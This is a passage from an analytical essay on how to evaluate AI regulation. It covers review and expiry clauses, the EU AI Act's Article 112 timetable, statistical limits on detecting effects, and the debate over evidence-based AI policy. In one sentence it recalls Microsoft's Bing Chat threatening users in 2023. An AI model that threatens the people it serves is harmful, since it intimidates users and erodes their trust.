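| Total | −3.8 | −2.9 | −0.9 |

The rule's estimated effect is 0.9 points, less than a quarter of the total fall. A third of that effect comes through the new tools.

The rule can also change how quickly new tools replace old ones. The AI Act's exemption for older systems, for example, gives vendors a reason to keep selling old designs. Suppose a similar exemption had kept the old tools in use for 70% of applications instead of 40%. The average with the rule would then be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1%, the same as without it (0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 7.1%). Applicants as a whole would be no better off, even though every tool would be better under the rule. An evaluator should count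 this delay against the rule rather than adjust the figures to remove it.

### When every group improves and the average gets worse

A change in what people use AI for can reverse the apparent result. In this invented example, a rule applies to AI systems that do both easy and hard tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Errors in easy tasks | Hard tasks | Errors in hard tasks | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
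| Year before the rule | 900 | 2% | 100 | 20% | 3.8% |
| Year after | 500 | 1% | 500 | 15% | 8.0% |

The systems got better at both kinds of task, but the overall error rate more than doubled because people gave them five times as many hard tasks. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also make a bad rule look effective. If the bottom row came first, the systems would have got worse at both kinds of task while the overall error rate fell from 8.0% to 3.8%. That could happen if a rule led companies to stop using AI for hard tasks and to neglect its quality on other tasks.

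The usual correction is to keep the mix of tasks fixed. If 90% of tasks had still been easy in the second year, the error rate would have been 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4%, down from 3.8%. Comparing these two rates shows whether the systems improved. People who want to know how often the public now encounters errors still need the unadjusted rate of 8.0%.

In the southern suburbs of Cook County, the 2023 valuations were one to two percentage points more accurate than those of 2020 in every price tier. The average error did not change, because the cheapest tier, where errors were twice the average, had grown from 21% to 28% of sales.

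### Remedies and their limits

Dividing harm by use corrects for growth in use only if the uses remain comparable. Suppose agents cause one incident per 1,000 hours of work, and the average task grows from half an hour to five hours. Incidents per 1,000 tasks rise from 0.5 to 5, although the agents are no more dangerous per hour. Hours are a better unit here, and reporting each type of task separately is better still, because an hour spent moving money carries more risk than an hour spent formatting slides.

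Evaluators can update a test without losing the trend by running the old and new versions on the same systems for a time. Suppose a group of systems averages 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, and a year later their successors average 60% on the new test. Without the overlap, the record would show a fall from 80% to 60%, even though scores on the new test rose by 10 points. Evaluators need to run both versions before developers withdraw the old systems and before the old test saturates, since a test on which every system scores 98% cannot show how the two scales correspond.

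A comparison group that adopts the same technology at the same time makes it much easier to isolate the rule's effect. If employers in Denver and Salt Lake City all switch to a new generation of hiring tools in the same year, difference-in-differences subtracts the effect of the switch that is common to both cities. But if the employers use the same product, any improvement the vendor makes because of Colorado's law would reach Salt Lake City too, and the comparison would miss it. An evaluator could instead look for vendors that build on the same language model but sell in different states.

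Reporting results separately for each generation of models shows whether an effect persists when the technology changes, but this reduces statistical power. If a study's cases are split equally among four generations, the smallest effect it can detect within one generation is twice as large as in the whole sample. Evaluators can still pool the generations for the main estimate and use the separate results as a rough check.

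All of this requires knowing which model produced each result. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version behind it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. But more audits mean more chances of a false alarm. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) points out that a method of comparing a model before and after an update can produce both more conclusive results and more errors.

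### Whether long evaluations are obsolete on arrival

A 2031 evaluation of the AI Act's hiring duties will describe tools that employers may have stopped using. Neuillé's complaint about rules could also apply to studies of them, because by the time researchers know how a rule affected one generation of AI, companies are selling another. Facchini's audit supports this worry, since after a year three of its four results described models that were no longer available in the same way, and the fourth was out of date.

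However, a duty can remain assessable for many years if the law defines it by what a system is used for or what a company must do. New York's law covers tools that score or screen candidates, whether they run on a simple formula or a language model, so an evaluator can check in any year whether employers have published their audits. Regulators can also carry a duty over from one technology to the next. China's algorithm registry, a database in which developers must file information about their algorithms, began with the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Regulators reused it for deep synthesis and then for generative AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI also kept the deep-synthesis labels for images and videos.

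This second view is convincing for compliance and for much of what companies do. Whether employers publish audits, for example, depends mainly on their incentives and on enforcement, and a new model doesn't change either very much. The view is less convincing for harm, because the harm a rule prevents depends on how much the systems would have caused without it. That amount can differ between generations of systems, just as it differed between three parts of Cook County.

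A long study is still worth doing if it spans several generations of models. Some faults persist from one model to the next, as the preference for elite graduates did, so findings about old systems may still be useful. If a rule reduced errors by a similar proportion in three successive generations, that would be a good reason to expect the same in the fourth. A precise estimate from a single generation would be much weaker evidence, even if it were more recent.

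## Setting review dates and deciding before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide whether to keep, change or repeal a rule long before anyone has studied it across several generations of models. Many laws schedule that decision with a review clause, which requires the government to evaluate the law by a set date. Under an expiry clause, or sunset clause, the law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it.

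### How long governments wait before a review

*Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2024) compared reviews in the UK, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU, and found that the typical review period is five years. Gibson knew the failures of the UK system first-hand because he chaired the committee that checks the quality of its reviews.

| Government | When a review is due | How often officials do it |
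|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually within five years of the rule's start | Less than 40% on time |
| Australia | Usually within five years; within two if the original impact assessment was inadequate | Close to 100% of the required reviews |
| EU | No fixed period, but before the Commission proposes to amend a law | 72% of relevant proposals in 2021, almost 90% in 2022 |

The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small firms. Agencies must also consider how much technology has changed in that time. If developers replace their models every year, an AI rule on this schedule could apply to ten generations of models before its first review.

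Australia completes more of its reviews partly because it requires fewer. They are compulsory only for rules that have a substantial or widespread effect on the economy, or whose original assessment was missing or inadequate. Australia also publishes a list of overdue reviews, and the prime minister follows up with the ministers responsible. The UK makes reviews a legal duty but has no penalty for missing one, and in 2023 auditors found a backlog of 63 in the environment department alone. The OECD found that only a few of its members have any consequences for missed reviews.

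A review can also come too late to influence the decision it was meant to inform. In February 2021 the UK government decided to raise the charge for a plastic bag from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops, but it didn't review the 5p charge until three months later. In that review, it also counted rising sales of sturdier "bags for life" as a success, although each of those bags does more environmental damage than a thinner one.

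The UK has considered holding reviews earlier, after two years. Gibson and Kenche warn that a review this early may show only how well officials introduced the rule, because its effects can take longer to emerge. They think a premature evaluation can be worse than none, because it uses resources and makes a better one less likely later.

Expiry clauses give officials a stronger reason to do the review on time. Under the UK's coalition government from 2010, these clauses required a review, usually within five years, and ended the rule after at most seven years. Expiry clauses work less well when many laws expire together. In 2022 the government proposed to let more than 2,400 laws inherited from the EU lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. There were actually closer to 4,000 such laws, and the government cut the list of those due to lapse to about 600, almost all of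 them defunct or duplicated.

Expiry clauses are also risky for rules against rare harms. A rule that cuts serious incidents from 20 a year to 14 has a 64% chance of producing a statistically significant result, even with five years of data from before and after it takes effect. If the law lapsed unless a study had found a significant effect, this rule would have a 36% chance of lapsing even though it works. It is safer to make expiry depend on whether the government has done the review than on whether the review has proved an effect.

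Reviewers also need to separate whether the rule was worth introducing from whether it is worth keeping. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies spent €10 million preparing for a rule, which then costs them €1 million a year and brings benefits of €2 million a year. After five years it has cost €15 million and delivered €10 million in benefits, so introducing it looks like a mistake. But repealing the rule would not recover the €10 million spent on preparation, and keeping it brings a net gain of €1 million a year.

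### The AI Act's review dates

When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, it did not postpone the reviews. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has changes to the articles immediately before and after the review clause, Article 112, but none to the clause itself. The full clause, which is also on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. It also sets dates for longer reports:

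- by 2 August 2028, on whether to extend the high-risk areas and transparency duties, on how well supervision works, and on the powers of the AI Office
- by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it
- by 2 August 2031, on enforcement

The table shows how long each duty will have applied by those dates.

| Duty | Applies from | By August 2028 | By August 2029 | By August 2031 |
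|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 6 months | 4 years 6 months | 6 years 6 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Marking of AI output from new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 8 months | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 | None | 1 year | 3 years |

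The reports will draw on less experience than this, because officials need time to collect and analyse data. If they need nine months, as in the central estimate for hiring tools, the data for the 2028 report would end in November 2027, a month before the first high-risk duties apply. The 2029 report would have 11 months of data on high-risk uses and three months on high-risk products.

The central estimate of the time needed to judge the hiring duties was 45 months, and the shortest was 21. The 2029 report is due 20 months after those duties begin, a month short of the shortest estimate. The 2031 report is due 44 months after they begin, a month short of the central estimate. The August 2033 report is the first general report that could reasonably contain an estimate of the duties' effect.

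The 2028 reports can still be useful. The European Commission must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the available technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. Most of these measures concern implementation, and officials can check them early. For instance, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If that is still true in 2028, the Commission can report it without estimating harm.

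Readers could mistake the 2029 report for a verdict on the whole Act. Legislators could have avoided this risk by counting the review period from the day the duties begin. Under the original timetable, the 2029 report would have come three years after the duties on high-risk uses began. If the Act had called for a report "three years after these duties first apply", the due date would have moved automatically to December 2030.

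In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), digital-rights groups including Amnesty International object that EU legislators changed the Act before testing it, without waiting for any of these reviews. They also say that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and provided no robust impact assessment. They argue that even the new ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images should have gone through the yearly check in Article 112.

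The evidence for the changes was uneven. The amending regulation, which the European Commission had proposed, justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and national authorities were late. Anyone could verify those problems before the duties applied, so there was no need to wait for a study of outcomes. The regulation's preamble cites companies' experience and the burden on small firms as reasons for weakening the duty on AI literacy. This is evidence about the cost of compliance, and the preamble gives no finding on whether the original duty had improved staff training, although that duty had applied for well over a year.

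### What can be concluded at each age

The next table shows what an evaluator can fairly conclude about a typical AI rule at different times after its application date. It assumes a baseline, working enforcement and, for changes in practice and harm, a suitable comparison group. Without these, the last two columns are too optimistic.

| Question | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
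| Do companies comply? | Whether the required documents exist and people can use them; a compliance rate, if the number of covered companies is known | Whether compliance is rising, and whether the agency finds violations | Whether compliance has lasted |
| Has practice changed? | Only sudden changes, such as withdrawn products | Whether companies fix faults faster | Whether the change has survived new generations of models |
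| Has a common harm fallen? | Too early to tell | A large fall, if companies and vendors acted quickly | A moderate fall, in the central case |
| Has a rare harm fallen? (20 incidents a year before the rule) | Only a fall of about 85% or more | Only a fall of about 53% or more | Only a fall of about 36% or more |
| Is the rule worth its cost? | Set-up costs only | Set-up and early running costs | A first comparison of costs and benefits |

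The percentages for rare harm come from the same square-root formula as the earlier estimates of waiting time. They assume 80% power, a baseline as long as the period after the rule, and an effect that begins on the first day. If companies need a year or two to change, even the five-year figure is too optimistic.

Evaluators can often detect a failure of implementation within months. A rule needs every step between the law and the result to work, so one broken step is enough to explain why it is achieving little, and a small sample can often reveal that step. Suppose officials believe that 80% of covered employers comply, but they inspect 20 at random and find only five complying. If the 80% figure were right, the chance of a result that poor would be less than one in a million. The inspections might take a few weeks.

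A finding like this is a reason to repair the rule, but it is little help in deciding whether to repeal it. An evaluator who declared New York's hiring law a failure in 2025 would have been judging a version that employers could largely ignore.

Success takes longer to establish because the evaluator must show that companies complied and changed what they do, that harm fell, and that it would not have fallen without the rule.

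Showing that a rule truly has no effect can take longer still. Suppose there were 200 incidents a year before a rule. Nine months of data on each side are enough to detect a fall of 30%. Now suppose the rule did nothing, and an evaluator wants to show that it changed incidents by less than about 10% in either direction. With the usual 80% power, an equivalence test needs roughly

2 × (2.93 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,700 incidents in each period.

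Here 0.10 is the largest change that would be too small to matter, and it must be at least 2.93 standard errors. At 200 incidents a year, that takes about eight and a half years of data on each side. A five-year review that finds no significant effect is therefore usually not enough to conclude that the rule does nothing.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

Governments face the same shortage of evidence when deciding whether to pass a rule. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also called for research on marginal risk, meaning the additional risk AI creates compared with what people can already do without it.

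There is a good case for this view. A strict rule aimed at the wrong danger imposes costs without protecting anyone, and governments are slow to remove rules. Researchers can also test marginal risk. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that plans for biological attacks were no more viable when made with a language model's help than with the internet alone. A legislator in 2023 could reasonably have used that result to argue against restricting the models RAND tested, but it is poor evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

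The argument has influenced legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and could supply some of the evidence he had asked for.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, and their lawyers may advise them not to write down dangers because the records could later appear in court. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident until it happens.

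For Casper and colleagues, whether to wait for more evidence depends on the type of rule. A substantive rule, such as a ban on a particular use, limits what developers may do with their systems. A process rule limits how they work, for example by making them register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they regard it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute.

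The two sides are closer than their argument suggests, and both could support a well-designed reporting duty. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, and wanted policymakers to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues complain mainly that these proposals were vague and gave regulators no particular role.

However, a process rule does not always produce evidence. New York's hiring law is a process rule, yet after two years nobody knew how many employers it covered. SB 53's duty to report incidents did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is plausible for requiring a few large developers to register their models, but less so for requiring yearly audits at thousands of ordinary employers.

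In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser distrust the certainty of both sides in the dispute over changing the AI Act. They point out that nobody knows the long-term effects of AI or which regulatory tools work best. They compare AI to early steam trains. Officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. Society also changes while governments wait, so waiting is not neutral. They think governments should act, treat the first version of a rule as provisional, and revise it as they learn.

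Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mainly worry that institutions prefer stability, so rules persist even when the evidence is against them. Gibson and Kenche give some support for this, since UK reviews very rarely lead to changes in the rule. AI laws have recently had the opposite problem. Colorado repealed its law and the EU rewrote parts of its own before either law's main duties took effect. Revision needs to be tied to evidence, because lobbyists can easily weaken a rule that is easy to revise.

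How much evidence a government demands should depend on how common the harm is. Biased hiring tools affect many people, so researchers could measure a change within a few years. A government can reasonably ask for that evidence before making a strict and expensive rule permanent. For a harm that occurs only twice a year, proof could take more than a lifetime, and a government that insisted on it would never act. To act on such a harm, a government would have to rely on evidence that arrives sooner, such as near misses and safety tests, and accept that its decision might be wrong.

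### Writing a law so that people can test it

Legislators can shorten the wait by requiring data collection in the law itself. The simplest step is to require a common format for reports, which New York's audits lacked.

A public archive can then hold the reports. The EU will have a public database of AI systems, but the 2026 amendments reduced what it contains. A provider that sells a system for a high-risk area, such as hiring, but decides that the system is not high-risk must still register it. EDRi points out that the public entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the provider's assessment, but outside researchers will find it harder to check whether providers are exempting themselves correctly.

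The Commission originally proposed removing this registration duty altogether, which would have created another case of null compliance. Keeping even a short entry lets researchers at least count the exemptions.

A phased introduction creates a comparison group. Legislators could divide 2,000 employers at random, with half starting in January 2028 and the rest two years later. A one-year gap would probably be too short, because the central estimate for hiring tools is that most of the change in practice takes two years. Employers that share a software vendor should start together to limit spillovers between the two groups.

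A random start makes applicants to half the employers wait two years for protection. This is easier to defend if the agency could not inspect everyone at first anyway, and much harder if the rule is meant to prevent deadly accidents or there is already strong evidence that it works. Ho and colleagues recommend randomised trials, pilots and continuous monitoring as parts of an approach that depends on the level of risk.

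The EU has created some smaller opportunities. By August 2027, every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test a system under official supervision before selling it. The amendments also let each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in certain products, including vehicles and machinery. Countries must notify the Commission before they begin, so evaluators will know when each one started. But companies and countries will take part voluntarily, so their results may not apply to those that don't.

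A pilot helps only if someone decides beforehand what to measure. Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law firm whose lawyers tried an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive. Another year of the trial would not have solved that problem.

Researchers also need access to the systems and the records. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts with AI vendors do not prevent them from testing the product. A law could extend this protection to everyone by making any contract term that forbids testing unenforceable. The AI Act now allows the AI Office to order companies it supervises to keep the data needed to assess compliance, which would preserve a baseline for later comparison. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can request documents from the authorities in machine-readable form. Neither power gives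 university researchers access, so they would need a separate right, with safeguards for personal data and trade secrets.

The department that introduced a rule usually reviews it, which gives officials a reason to find that it worked. In 2023, Australia announced a central evaluation body that can lead reviews of contentious policies with the departments concerned. Such a body still depends on departments for much of its data, so it too needs a common reporting format.

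### Saying in advance what would change the rule

A law can also state which findings would lead legislators to tighten, loosen or repeal it. These invented conditions for a hiring-audit rule show how that might work:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| After one year, random inspections find fewer than half of covered employers complying | Inspect more employers and keep the duty as it is |
| After two years, most employers comply but fix faults no faster than the comparison group | Tighten the rule by adding a duty to fix faults |
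| After three years, audits of simple tools find almost no faults | Loosen the rule by requiring those audits every three years |
| After five years, a large study rules out any worthwhile improvement | Repeal or replace the rule |
| After five years, the study is too small to tell | Keep the rule for a fixed period and collect more data |

The last row matters most because it will often describe the actual result. Without it, supporters and opponents can each present an inconclusive study as proof.

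The number of reported incidents should not trigger any of these responses. Because of the reporting effect, a law that tightened automatically when reports rose would punish companies for reporting honestly. The results of random inspections are a better trigger because companies cannot easily influence which ones are inspected.

The European Commission originally planned to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties until it confirmed that companies had adequate support, such as standards, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and 12 months for products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would have begun by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for products.

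Legislators instead made those last dates the fixed start dates, which makes evaluation easier as long as they don't change them. Under the conditional version, if the Commission had given its confirmation in March 2027, the hiring duties would have begun that September, and evaluators would have had only six months' notice to record a baseline. The conditional version did have the advantage of linking the duties to companies' ability to meet them.

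### Costs and uncertainty for companies

More detailed reporting costs money, especially for small companies relative to their size, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the expense. Estimates of that cost can be too high or too low. Gibson and Kenche note that industries opposing a rule tend to predict high costs and then find cheaper ways to comply. Official estimates can leave out indirect costs, such as products that companies never develop.

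The EU has responded by extending some simplified duties, including shorter technical documentation, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover below €150 million. EDRi objects that a company of that size can still build a dangerous system. Shorter documentation would also give evaluators less detailed information about a large group of providers.

Sampling would reduce the burden without losing as much evidence. If a rule covers 2,000 companies, the agency could ask all of them for a one-page report and choose 200 at random each year to write a detailed one. Each company would write a detailed report once every ten years on average. With 200 reports, the agency could estimate the compliance rate to within about 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish 40% compliance from 80%, but not to detect a small improvement from one year to the next. A few large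 companies with especially risky systems could file the detailed report every year.

Conditions for changing a rule create a different problem, because a company may hesitate to spend money on a duty that could disappear. It may also wait if it expects the duty to become stricter, to avoid redesigning its system twice. Legislators can reduce this hesitation by allowing changes only at set review dates and giving companies at least a year's notice.

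Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they already face a good deal of it, as Colorado's repeal and the EU's delay showed. A company can plan more easily for a 2030 review with published conditions than for a change that depends on the next round of lobbying.
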